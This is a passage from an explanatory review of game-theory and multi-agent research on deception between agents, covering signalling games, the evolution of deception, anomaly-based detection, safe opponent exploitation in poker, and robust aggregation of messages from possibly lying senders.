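They do so in a way that cancels out the habits of the simple players. Truth-tellers and liars always attack Calais, so sophisticated senders attack Normandy often enough to bring the overall chance of an attack on Calais down to 0.42 after either message. A receiver then loses 0.58 on average whether it defends Normandy (1.4 × 0.42) or Calais (1 × 0.58), so believing, inverting and ignoring the message all give the same result. Sophisticated receivers similarly compensate for the believers and inverters, so every kind of sender gains 0.58 on average. At a = 1.4, sophisticated players can cancel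 the simple players' habits completely if at least 58% of senders are sophisticated and neither believers nor inverters exceed 42% of receivers.

The sophisticated players thus protect the simple ones from exploitation, though only by pursuing their own interests. This doesn't always leave the simple players better off. Inverters lose less than the 0.84 in the earlier example, but believers lose more than the 0.48 they lost when most senders told the truth.

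Crawford suggests that sophisticated types would spread until their advantage disappeared and then coexist with simple types. If being sophisticated lowers an agent's payoff, sophisticated types should stop spreading sooner, while their advantage is still large enough to offset that loss.

### Whether cooperation survives deception

Crawford's players are enemies, so they have no cooperation to lose. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, study a population in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Random pairs play a game, and each individual has inherited preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Each level n above 1 lowers an individual's payoff by k_n. An individual can deceive only opponents at lower levels, and only some of the time.

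A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim expect any action. The victim then chooses its best response to that false expectation. If deception fails, or if both players have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium based on those preferences.

An outcome is efficient if it gives the two players the highest possible total payoff. Heller and Mohlin show that only efficient outcomes can be stable in games where different outcomes always have different payoffs. If a population played inefficiently, mutants could behave like everyone else towards outsiders but play efficiently with each other, and they would spread.

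An efficient outcome can still fall to deceivers. Let g be the most that a player can gain by deviating from the outcome while its partner sticks to it, and let p_n be the probability that a level-n individual deceives a level-1 individual. A rare deceiver in a population of level-1 cooperators then gains g with probability p_n but always loses k_n, so it spreads if p_n·g is greater than k_n. The efficient outcome is therefore stable only if

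g ≤ min(k_n/p_n), taken over all levels n above 1.

Heller and Mohlin call the right-hand side the effective cost of deception. The condition is also sufficient if players can punish deviations with an action that keeps an opponent below the efficient payoff.

Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each in a prisoner's dilemma and a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, so g = 2. If being at level 2 lowers an individual's payoff by 0.5 and lets it deceive level 1 opponents 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and cooperation is stable as long as no higher level has a ratio below 2. If the deception succeeds 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.67 and cooperation is no longer stable. Games of this kind then have no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle between naive cooperators and mixtures of cognitive levels that play inefficiently.

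In rock-paper-scissors, where many outcomes have the same payoffs, players at different levels of reasoning can coexist permanently. In one of their examples, level 2 always beats level 1, but being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1 in every game. If a tenth of the population is at level 1, its members lose 1 in 90% of their games and average −0.9. Level-2 players win 1 in 10% of their games and average 0 in the rest, so after the deduction of 1 they also average −0.9. Everyone would average 0 if the whole population were at level 1.

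The cooperative half of the result depends on the assumption that players who are not deceived always see each other's preferences. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, no matter how much deception lowers the deceiver's payoff. The finding that stable outcomes must be efficient holds up better when Heller and Mohlin relax this assumption.

### One step ahead

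More reasoning doesn't always help. Crawford derives his simple types from a chain of steps in which an agent needs to be exactly one step ahead of its opponent. The most naive receiver believes the message, so a sender that expects this will lie. A receiver that expects the lie inverts the message, a sender that expects inversion tells the truth, and a receiver that expects the truth believes again. This last receiver has reasoned the furthest, but the first liar fools it as easily as it fools the most naive one.

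*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) models the evolution of agents that deceive and agents that investigate deception, with the depth of theory of mind varying within both groups. Investigators come to dominate deceivers only if they reason one level deeper. Dominance therefore cycles, as each side has an incentive to reason more deeply than the other. In the Deceiver's Game, by contrast, investigators could defeat deceivers without reasoning more deeply. How long such a race can last depends on how much each extra level of reasoning lowers an agent's payoff. In Heller and Mohlin's model, this reduction grows without limit, so adding another level eventually stops being worthwhile.

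Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study what a shallower reasoner can do without reasoning more deeply. Their agents reason at numbered levels. A level −1 agent reacts to events without modelling its opponent, a level-0 agent assumes its opponent is at level −1, a level-1 agent assumes its opponent is at level 0, and so on. An agent therefore has no model of an opponent at its own level or above, and may misinterpret such an opponent however long it watches.

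Their main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers a share of it to the receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two kinds of level −1 sender. A random sender picks each offer from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with equal probability. A threshold sender starts low and raises its offer after a refusal, but always keeps a minimum share for itself, either 0.1 or 0.5.

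The receiver handles both threshold and random senders well. It refuses a threshold sender's offers until they stop improving. It accepts everything from a random sender, because refusing has no effect on later offers. A level-1 sender can predict this behaviour and exploit it. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never do, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then makes low offers, and the receiver accepts them.

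Using Bayes' theorem does not protect the receiver from being deceived. A random sender is as likely to produce any one sequence of offers as any other, so a long run of low offers does not look unusual if the sender is random. On average, the level-1 sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold was 0.5.

### Noticing behaviour that a model cannot explain

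The receiver could have noticed that something was wrong, because a random sender's offers should average 0.5. Alon and colleagues build a defence on this kind of mismatch. It allows an agent to detect that its opponent is outside its model even if it can't work out what the opponent is doing. In the ultimatum game, it works as follows:

1. For each type of sender that it can model, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and the rewards it would have earned from them.
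2. It compresses the actual sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. A sequence that repeats the same offer too often compresses unusually well.
3. It checks whether its total reward so far is within the range that it earned in the simulations.
4. It rules out any type that fails either test and does not reconsider that type later.
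5. It continues to use its normal strategy while at least one type remains. Once it has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers.

Refusing every offer hurts the receiver as well as the sender, so the defence is meant to work mainly as a threat. A level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, including its tests, and foresee when it will stop accepting offers.

The sender still pretended to be random, but had to vary its offers and make some higher ones to pass the tests. With one pair of settings, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the sender kept up the pretence for as long as this was profitable and then set off the alarm, which ended the exchange. With a stricter test of the pattern of offers, the sender that wanted to keep at least 0.1 set off the alarm after six rounds.

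A more equal result was not always better for the receiver. Without the defence, it earned about 0.1 per round from a deceptive sender. Against the sender with the low threshold, most settings improved on this, and the best doubled it to about 0.2, but some reduced the receiver's reward by more than half. The sender with the high threshold would not make offers that passed the tests, so the exchange usually broke down early. The receiver then earned less than 0.1 per round at all but the loosest settings, although the sender lost a lot too. Such a breakdown is useful if it persuades senders to leave the receiver alone, but it is a poor result for a receiver that plays this game only once.

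Detection could also help cooperation survive in Heller and Mohlin's model. In the example where a deceiver succeeds 30% of the time, halving its success rate would double the effective cost of deception from 1.67 to 3.33. That is more than the gain of 2 from defecting, so cooperation would become stable again. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would reduce the cooperators' payoffs.

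### Calling a bluff

Alon and colleagues' second example is a zero-sum game that also lasts 12 rounds. One of two payoff tables, selected at random, applies for the whole game. Each entry shows how much the sender gains and the receiver loses. Only the sender knows which table applies, and its choices of row are signals to the receiver. Both players choose at the same time in each round, and neither sees its payoffs until the end of the game.

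| Sender's choice | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Middle | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Middle | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level −1 sender assumes that the receiver chooses columns at random, so it plays the row with the higher average payoff. This is Top in Game 1, where Top averages 2 and Bottom averages 0.67, and Bottom in Game 2. A level-0 receiver can therefore infer the game from the sender's choice. It plays Middle in Game 1 and Left in Game 2 and loses nothing.

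A level-1 sender exploits this inference. In Game 1, it opens with Bottom, the receiver concludes that they are playing Game 2 and chooses Left, and the sender gains 4. The average gap between the sender's and receiver's payoffs was 7 points per round, out of a possible 8.

A level-2 receiver expects this bluff. It takes the choice of Bottom as a sign of Game 1, plays Right and gains 2. Its scepticism comes from theory of mind, as it asks why a sender that wanted to mislead it would have chosen that row. It still learns from the signal, but takes it to mean the opposite.

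This scepticism backfires against a sender that isn't bluffing. A receiver that mistakes a level −1 sender's choice of Bottom in Game 2 for a bluff plays Right and loses 2, whereas a trusting receiver would lose nothing. If a share q of senders bluff, a receiver that always assumes a bluff earns 2q − 2(1 − q) on average, and one that never does earns −4q, so scepticism is better only when q is above 0.25. This calculation assumes the senders' habits are fixed, but it shows that a receiver needs to know how common bluffing is as well as how a bluff works.

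The level-1 sender is now at a disadvantage because it has no model of a receiver that sees through bluffs. It attributes the receiver's odd choices to random error and keeps losing. When Alon and colleagues gave the sender their defence, it detected that no level-0 receiver would behave this way and switched to the row with the best worst-case result. In Game 1 that row is Top, which an honest sender would also have played. The level-2 receiver responded with Middle, and both earned 0.

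The defence works better in this zero-sum game than in the ultimatum game because an agent can protect itself without giving up anything both players could have shared. In the ultimatum game, it can punish a deceiver only by giving up its own share of the money.

### When suspicion is mistaken

The same alarm can go off when nobody is deceiving the receiver, because a random sender sometimes produces an unusual run of offers. A receiver that accepts every offer from a truly random sender earns about 0.5 per round, but with the defence it earned about 0.4 even at the loosest settings. The probability of a false alarm was below one half at those settings and rose to almost 1 at strict ones.

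On these figures, the defence gains the receiver at most about 0.1 per round against a deceptive sender with a low threshold and loses at least about 0.1 against a random one. In a population of these two types, it would raise the receiver's average reward only if at least half of the senders were deceptive. The defence would be more worthwhile if the threat also kept deceivers away, but Alon and colleagues did not simulate senders that could choose their targets.

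A false alarm can occur if the receiver started with wrong assumptions about ordinary senders or if the sender behaves erratically. An unusually generous sender can also set off the alarm, because the receiver checks whether its own total reward is too high as well as too low. So can an opponent that is less sophisticated than expected, since each agent models only opponents exactly one level below itself. Alon and colleagues suggest that agents could model all lower levels and replace the all-or-nothing alarm with an estimate of how well the observed behaviour fits each type. A receiver could then respond to weak evidence of deception with something milder than refusing every offer.

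They also propose that an oversensitive alarm could explain paranoia. Another explanation is that paranoid people reason too deeply about others' intentions and see plans where there are none. With an oversensitive alarm, a person could become just as suspicious by treating too many ordinary events as anomalies, without imagining any particular plan. The evidence for this comes from simulated agents, so it shows that an oversensitive alarm can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it does so in people.

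## Limiting the loss from acting on a model of an opponent

An alarm like the one Alon and colleagues tested goes off only after an opponent has behaved oddly, and by then the agent may have lost a lot. An agent can instead limit its losses in advance by choosing a strategy that does well if the agent's model of the opponent is right and doesn't lose too much if the model is wrong. Most research on this concerns two-player zero-sum games such as poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

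### Gain and exploitability

Each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average payoff, v, whatever the opponent does. This is the *value* of the game to that player. Neither player can guarantee itself more, and in equilibrium both earn exactly their values. Let u(σ, τ) be a player's average payoff when it plays strategy σ and its opponent plays τ. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, measure what the player wins by adapting to τ as

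gain(σ, τ) = u(σ, τ) − v.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measure what it risks as

ex(σ) = max over τ of [v − u(σ, τ)].

A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the payoff that the safest strategy guarantees. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0, but it may win far less from a weak opponent than one adapted to that opponent would.

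In rock-paper-scissors, let a win earn 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time, and the game's value v is 0. Suppose an opponent has played rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so it gains an average of 0.25 per round. But an opponent that expects paper can play scissors every time, so always playing paper can lose 1 per round and its exploitability is 1.

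Suppose a share t of the opponents with this history are setting a trap and switch to scissors. Always playing paper then earns 0.25(1 − t) − t on average, which is positive only when t is below 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. This is the same calculation as in the deal example, with the gain of 0.25 in place of G and the exploitability of 1 in place of L.

Best responses are just as fragile in real games. Johanson and colleagues modelled seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em, typically from five million hands each, and computed a response to each model. The response to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a strategy close to equilibrium beat it by 93. The same response lost between 305 and 701 per hand to the other seven programs in the test, compared with the 750 a player would lose by folding every hand.

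### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the *restricted Nash response*. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise, and that it can't tell which of the two is happening. It then finds an equilibrium of this modified game and plays its own part of it. In a zero-sum game, this means choosing the σ that maximises

p × gain(σ, model) − (1 − p) × ex(σ),

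because an opponent that plays freely does as much harm as it can. The result is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, 1 − p is the share of opponents that are setting a trap, and three strategies cover every case.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain against the model | Exploitability | Best when the share of trappers is |
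|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | below 11% |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | between 11% and 33% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | above 33% |

The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the best response's gain with a third of its exploitability. It drops scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move, but keeps rock as protection against a trapper's scissors. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes a cruder compromise as a baseline, in which the agent tosses a biased coin before each game to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. If the agent plays the best response, paper, in a random third of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest, its exploitability is again 0.33, but it gains only 0.083.

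When p is above 0, a restricted Nash response gains at least as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. If the response has exploitability ε, it earns v − ε against the opponent's free play, and any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least that much against the same free play. If the other strategy also earned more against the model, it would earn more against the mixture of the model and the free play. This is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response to that mixture.

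The quality of this compromise depends on the game. In matching pennies, each player has only two moves, and there is no equivalent of keeping rock. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that a strategy in this game that misses at most 1 − λ of the available payoff when its belief is right must risk missing at least 1 + λ when the belief is wrong. Lowering the first bound therefore raises the second by the same amount.

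Poker is much more forgiving. Johanson and colleagues set p for each of the seven models so that the response had an exploitability of about 100. The response to A60 then won 582 per hand from A60 instead of 2,170, but it lost no more than 45 to any other program. Averaged over all eight opponents, the seven responses earned between 43 and 78, and the near-equilibrium strategy earned 56. A robust response to the wrong model is thus about as good as using no model, and most of the profit comes from knowing which opponent one is facing. An agent that used its results so far to choose among four of these responses beat two unfamiliar programs by more than the near-equilibrium strategy did. A similar agent that chose among full best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

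The right value of p varies. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, found that values between 0.5 and 0.8 gave a noticeable gain with little exploitability in four small games. But in the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent should ignore the model unless p exceeds two-thirds.

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, object that preparing for an opponent who responds perfectly to one's own strategy is too conservative. If the model is only slightly wrong, even a full best response to it does only slightly worse than expected. For example, if each of the opponent's three probabilities is within 0.05 of the model, always playing paper still gains at least 0.15 per round. The argument is good when the errors come from a small sample or an opponent's random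 variation. It doesn't help against a trap, because a trapper deliberately departs far from the model. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts very conservatively and turns aggressive once the other player has adapted.

### Trusting a model only where there is data

A model built from observations is more accurate in some situations than in others. Johanson and Bowling tested restricted Nash responses against a slightly over-aggressive poker program and found that the responses overfitted. As p rose, the responses won more from the model but eventually less from the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made them less profitable and more exploitable. They were also useless when the data came from the program playing against itself, because self-play never reached many of the situations the model had to cover. The model assumed that the program would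 call in any situation missing from the data.

Johanson and Bowling's *data-biased response* replaces the single p with a separate probability for each decision the opponent can face. If the agent has seen the opponent make a decision n times, one version sets the probability to

P_max × n/(s + n),

where P_max is the most the agent will ever trust the model and s controls how fast trust grows. With s = 1 and P_max = 1, the agent gives the model no weight where it has no data, a weight of 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Where the weight is 0, it prepares for the worst. This version did not overfit, even with P_max at 1. Another, in which the weight grew in a straight line over the first ten observations, also held up with very little data. It gained almost nothing from 100 or 1,000 games, but as long as P_max was below 1 it became only marginally more exploitable.

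The method protects against having too little data better than it protects against deception. More data makes a model more reliable only if the opponent keeps behaving the same way, and a patient trapper can supply as much data as the agent wants. Once n is large, only P_max keeps the agent from trusting the trapper completely.

### Risking only what the opponent's mistakes have yielded

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) limits the loss over a whole series of games. The agent keeps a running total of what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes, which the paper calls gifts, and never plays a strategy whose exploitability exceeds that total. It can therefore exploit an opponent and still expect to earn at least the value of the game overall. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that earlier work had conjectured this was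 impossible.

For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses to the other three. If the opponent plays it once while the agent is playing the equilibrium mixture, the agent gains 1 and has a credit of 1. It can then risk playing paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the credit is gone, and the agent returns to the equilibrium mixture having lost nothing overall. If the opponent plays rock, the credit grows to 2. Lucky wins don't count towards the credit, because an agent that risked them would give a strong opponent openings without having received anything in exchange.

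In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the agent can never start exploiting its opponent under the rule, because the equilibrium mixture earns 0 on average against every opponent. There are therefore no gifts, and the credit stays at 0. To profit from an opponent that favours rock, the agent has to risk a loss, though the amount at risk can be small. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines safe play with a learning rule that does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and proves that an agent can exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk".

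### Certifying a strategy before playing it

The agent can also check each strategy before using it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a budget for exploitability and let an agent play only strategies that it has found to be within the budget. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and repeats these steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations, such as holding the same private card and facing a raise.
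2. At set points in the match, it compares these frequencies with equilibrium play. It flags an action only if the whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. In theory, the chance of any false flag against a fixed opponent is at most 5% over the match.
3. It builds a model from the smallest deviations that fit the data. If the opponent should raise 10% of the time and the interval runs from 28% to 52%, the model adds only 18 points.
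4. It computes a restricted response to this model for some value of p.
5. It calculates the exploitability of that complete strategy by working through the whole game against the worst possible opponent. If the result is within the budget, it plays the strategy. If not, it tries a lower p or keeps a strategy that has already passed.

Step 5 doesn't use the model. If no opponent can win more than B above its own value, then in a zero-sum game the agent earns at least v − B on average, even against an opponent that knows its strategy. A bad model can therefore make the agent miss a profit, but it can't raise the expected loss above the budget.

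Li and Huang tested this on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Twelve scripted opponents made one or two glaring blunders, such as folding the best possible hand, and twelve others deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows average gains over the last fifth of each match.

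| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Certified responses | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Best response to a perfect model | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

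The yes-or-no gate plays the equilibrium strategy, tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands, and switches to a full best response once these trials confirm a profit. It lost to three opponents because it kept running inconclusive trials. Certified responses gained about six times as much as the gate. The restricted response with a fixed p did nearly as well as the certified ones and happened to stay within the budget, so certification mainly guaranteed that the budget would be met rather than increasing profit. That guarantee matters because a fixed p is a guess, and in a smaller comparison with six of the opponents, p = 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

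The certified agent earned only 18% of what it could have earned with a perfect model, and it never learned to exploit 11 of the 24 opponents. Nearly all of these 11 made small errors spread over many decisions. The agent needs roughly 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%, but in 800 hands it got between 40 and 155 in each group of situations. With a different kind of confidence interval, it moved away from equilibrium play against one of the twelve subtle opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The agent can also fail to exploit large errors. In a version of the game with more cards, three opponents made errors worth about 1.3 chips per hand, but in situations so rare that the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

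In return, the agent was hard to trap. Li and Huang wrote an opponent that played badly until the agent adapted, then switched to the best response. The certified agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to it, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25. But the budget applies to each hand separately, so the guarantee alone would permit an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule permits no expected loss over the series, but the agent can't start exploiting an opponent until it has received gifts.

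Step 5 is possible only in games small enough for a computer to work through completely, and full Texas hold'em is far too large. Milec and colleagues' method for large games looks only a few moves ahead but still uses the model to predict mistakes beyond that point. It more than doubled the payoff against opponents that made such mistakes. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict for large games, because the strategies that computers can find for these games are exploitable even before they are adapted to an opponent.

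### When both sides can gain

All these guarantees measure losses relative to v, which is a sensible baseline in a zero-sum game. The safest strategy there is also an equilibrium strategy, and a competent opponent would never let the agent earn more than v. An agent that plays safe therefore gives up only the profit it could have made from the opponent's mistakes.

The deal example is different because honest senders have something to offer. If a tenth of senders lie, accepting every deal earns 0.6 on average, while declining every deal earns 0. But accepting every deal has an exploitability of 3. Under Li and Huang's budget of 0.15, the receiver could accept only one deal in twenty, since 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and would earn an average of 0.03 per deal offered. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the receiver would never accept a first deal, because it gains no credit while it declines everything.

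Equilibrium play can also be unsafe. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. Against an opponent that always drives straight, that strategy averages −1.9, whereas always swerving guarantees at least −1.

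Ganzfried's *safe equilibrium* is a compromise between these two strategies. The agent assumes that its opponent tries to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise acts in its own interest, and it plays a best response to this mixture. In Chicken, a hostile driver always goes straight. If ε is below 0.1, a self-interested driver goes straight just often enough to bring the total probability of going straight to 10%, so the agent can keep playing its equilibrium strategy. If ε is above 0.1, the agent should always swerve. In another of Ganzfried's examples, the agent chooses which of three targets to defend, and when ε is between 0.314 and 0.569, it should play neither its equilibrium strategy nor its safest one. A safe equilibrium always exists, but computing one is at least as hard as computing an ordinary equilibrium.

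For the receiver in the deal example, this is much better than preparing only for the worst. If self-interested senders do best by being honest, perhaps because they want repeat business, the receiver should accept deals when ε is below 0.25. But ε covers only hostile senders. Self-interested senders will also lie if they gain from it, and then the receiver should decline even when no sender is hostile. To use a safe equilibrium, the receiver must therefore know what senders gain from lying. The restricted Nash response doesn't need this information because it treats every departure from the model as hostile, but this also makes it too cautious with partners that mean no harm.

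Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, let an agent set its confidence in a prediction separately from the loss it is willing to risk. This helps because a receiver can be 95% sure that a sender is honest and still be unable to withstand a loss of 3.

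## Combining messages from many senders

A receiver that hears several senders can compare what they say. In the deal example, when 30% of senders lie, the receiver should ignore a lone recommendation. But two senders that recommend the same deal can be worth believing, as long as they don't lie together.

### Weighing independent messages

Suppose that half of all deals are good and that several senders each call the same deal "good" or "bad". A sender's reliability, r, is the probability that its message is right, which is the same for good and bad deals. If honest senders are always right and liars are always wrong, an unfamiliar sender has r = 1 − q. Suppose also that the senders are independent, so one sender's lie doesn't make another's more likely.

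By Bayes' theorem, each "good" multiplies the odds that the deal is good by r/(1 − r), and each "bad" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + Σ mᵢ × log[rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)],

where mᵢ is +1 if sender i says "good" and −1 if it says "bad". This is log-odds pooling. A sender that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right half the time gets 0. A sender that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, because the receiver can learn as much by inverting its messages. One sender with a reliability of 90% outweighs two with 70%, but not three.

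The receiver should take the deal when the log odds that it is good exceed log(L/G), which is log 3, or 1.10. When 30% of senders lie, one "good" message adds only 0.85. Two add 1.69, which raises the probability that the deal is good to 0.84. The table shows what the receiver earns when 30% of senders lie. If it always knew the truth, it would earn 0.50.

| Senders | "Good" messages needed | Average gain per deal offered |
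|---|---|---|
| 1 | One is not enough | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.33 |

A bare majority is not enough with these stakes. If three of five senders say "good", the deal is good with probability 0.7, but the receiver needs 0.75 to accept it.

Liars that call every deal "good" are easier to handle. If honest senders are always right, a single "bad" proves that the deal is bad, and a bad deal gets unanimous recommendations only if every sender is a liar. With three senders and q = 0.3, that happens to 2.7% of bad deals.

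### Liars that coordinate

Log-odds pooling fails when senders are not independent. Suppose one party controls four of five senders and makes them all send the same message. The fifth sender is independent, and each of the five is right 70% of the time. The four say "good" and the fifth says "bad".

A receiver that treats all five messages as independent counts three more "good" messages than "bad" ones. It concludes that the deal is good with probability 0.93 and expects to gain 0.71 by taking it. But the four identical messages contain only as much information as one, and the fifth cancels it, so the deal is good with probability 0.5 and taking it loses 1 on average. The party could make the receiver even more confident by adding more senders.

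If the receiver knows which senders belong together, it can count them as one. To find out, it has to compare their mistakes, because each of the four controlled senders is right as often as the independent one. Two independent senders with a reliability of 70% are both wrong on 9% of deals, while two of the controlled senders are both wrong on 30%. This comparison also detects honest senders that copy each other or rely on the same source. It fails if the controlled senders behave independently until the one time they all lie.

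### Means, medians and trimmed means

If an agent combines reported amounts in the obvious way, by taking their mean, a single liar among n senders can move the result as far as it likes, because adding x to one report adds x/n to the mean. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates that others send it. An attacker can learn to mislead this agent by sending extreme coordinates.

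The median, or middle report, limits this damage. Suppose five honest senders report 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, and two liars report 1,000. The liars raise the mean from 10 to 293, but the median only from 10 to 11. As long as fewer than half of the senders lie, the median always stays within the range of the honest reports.

A trimmed mean drops the t highest and t lowest reports and averages the rest. In this example, with t = 2, it averages 10, 11 and 13 and gives 11.3. If there are at most t liars, every remaining report falls within the range of the honest ones. The receiver therefore needs to know an upper limit on the number of liars, but not who they are.

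Neither method removes a lie's effect completely. The liars would have moved the median just as far by reporting 13, which looks ordinary. They can move it further when the honest senders disagree more. If the honest reports were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the same two liars could move the median from 10 to 15.

If every sender is honest and their errors follow a normal distribution, the median of a large group's reports has about 57% more variance than the mean, so a receiver using the median needs about 57% more senders to be equally accurate. A trimmed mean loses less accuracy if it drops only a few reports.

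### When the receivers must agree

The task is harder when several receivers must also agree with each other. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this as the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can tell each other what they heard. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

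If messages are unsigned, traitors can misreport what others told them. In that case, a procedure that always works exists only if there are more than three times as many agents as traitors. With three traitors, for example, there must be at least ten agents, including the traitors.

With three agents, one traitor can make the two loyal ones follow different orders. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, and lieutenant B claims that the commander said "retreat". B may be lying, so A must attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did tell B to retreat, B must retreat by the same reasoning.

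The result covers traitors that coordinate and behave in the most damaging way possible. It assumes that every message arrives, that receivers know who sent it, and that they notice if an expected message is missing. If agents can sign messages in a way nobody can forge, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

The result guarantees agreement but not truth. A treacherous commander can order every lieutenant into the same disastrous attack, and a signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. The limit doesn't apply to a single receiver that hears every sender directly and doesn't need to agree with anyone else. That receiver can learn the truth by following the majority if more than half of the senders are honest and all the honest ones know the truth. If honest senders make mistakes, even a group with no traitors can agree on something false.

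### Acting on random subsets of messages

Medians and trimmed means work on numbers, but many messages are harder to average. Sun and colleagues' defence takes the median of the actions that different sets of messages lead to. They designed it for agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An attacker may change some of the messages that an agent receives, which has the same effect as lying senders. The defence has three steps:

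1. The agent trains without attackers. Each time it acts, it sees its own observations and only k of the incoming messages, picked at random.
2. When attackers may be present, it works out what it would do after seeing each possible subset of k messages.
3. If the action is a quantity, such as a speed, the agent takes the median of the results. If it is a choice between options, the agent picks the option with the most votes.

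A liar can influence only the subsets that include its message. If most subsets contain no liars, the median action lies between two actions that liar-free subsets recommend. With n messages and at most f liars, this requires

(n − f choose k) > ½ × (n choose k),

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Each message added to a subset is another chance to include a liar, so k must be small. With 29 incoming messages and 3 liars, 90% of single messages are honest, but only 55% of subsets of five are free of liars. For subsets of six, the share is 48%, so the largest k that satisfies the condition is 5. If k is 1, the defence works as long as fewer than half of the senders lie.

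Even with this guarantee, the median action can be a bad one. Sun and colleagues point out that if honest messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 should also be safe. But if some subsets suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median could be to drive straight into it.

For choices between options, the winner must get more votes than there are subsets containing a liar, so that at least one liar-free subset must have voted for it. In the example with 29 messages, 52,975 of the 118,755 subsets of five contain a liar. When there are only two options, such as taking or declining a deal, the winner always gets enough votes, but the protection is weak. If every subset with a liar voted for the wrong option, that option could win even though 90% of the liar-free subsets voted against it.

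Sun and colleagues tested the defence in two simulated tasks. In one, nine agents looked for food of their own colour and told each other where they had seen it. In the other, ten distributors shared information about customer demand. The agents used k = 2, which protects against two liars in both tasks. With one or two liars, they earned about as much as with none, even when the attacker had learned which messages would do the most harm. Undefended agents sometimes earned less under attack than agents that received no messages.

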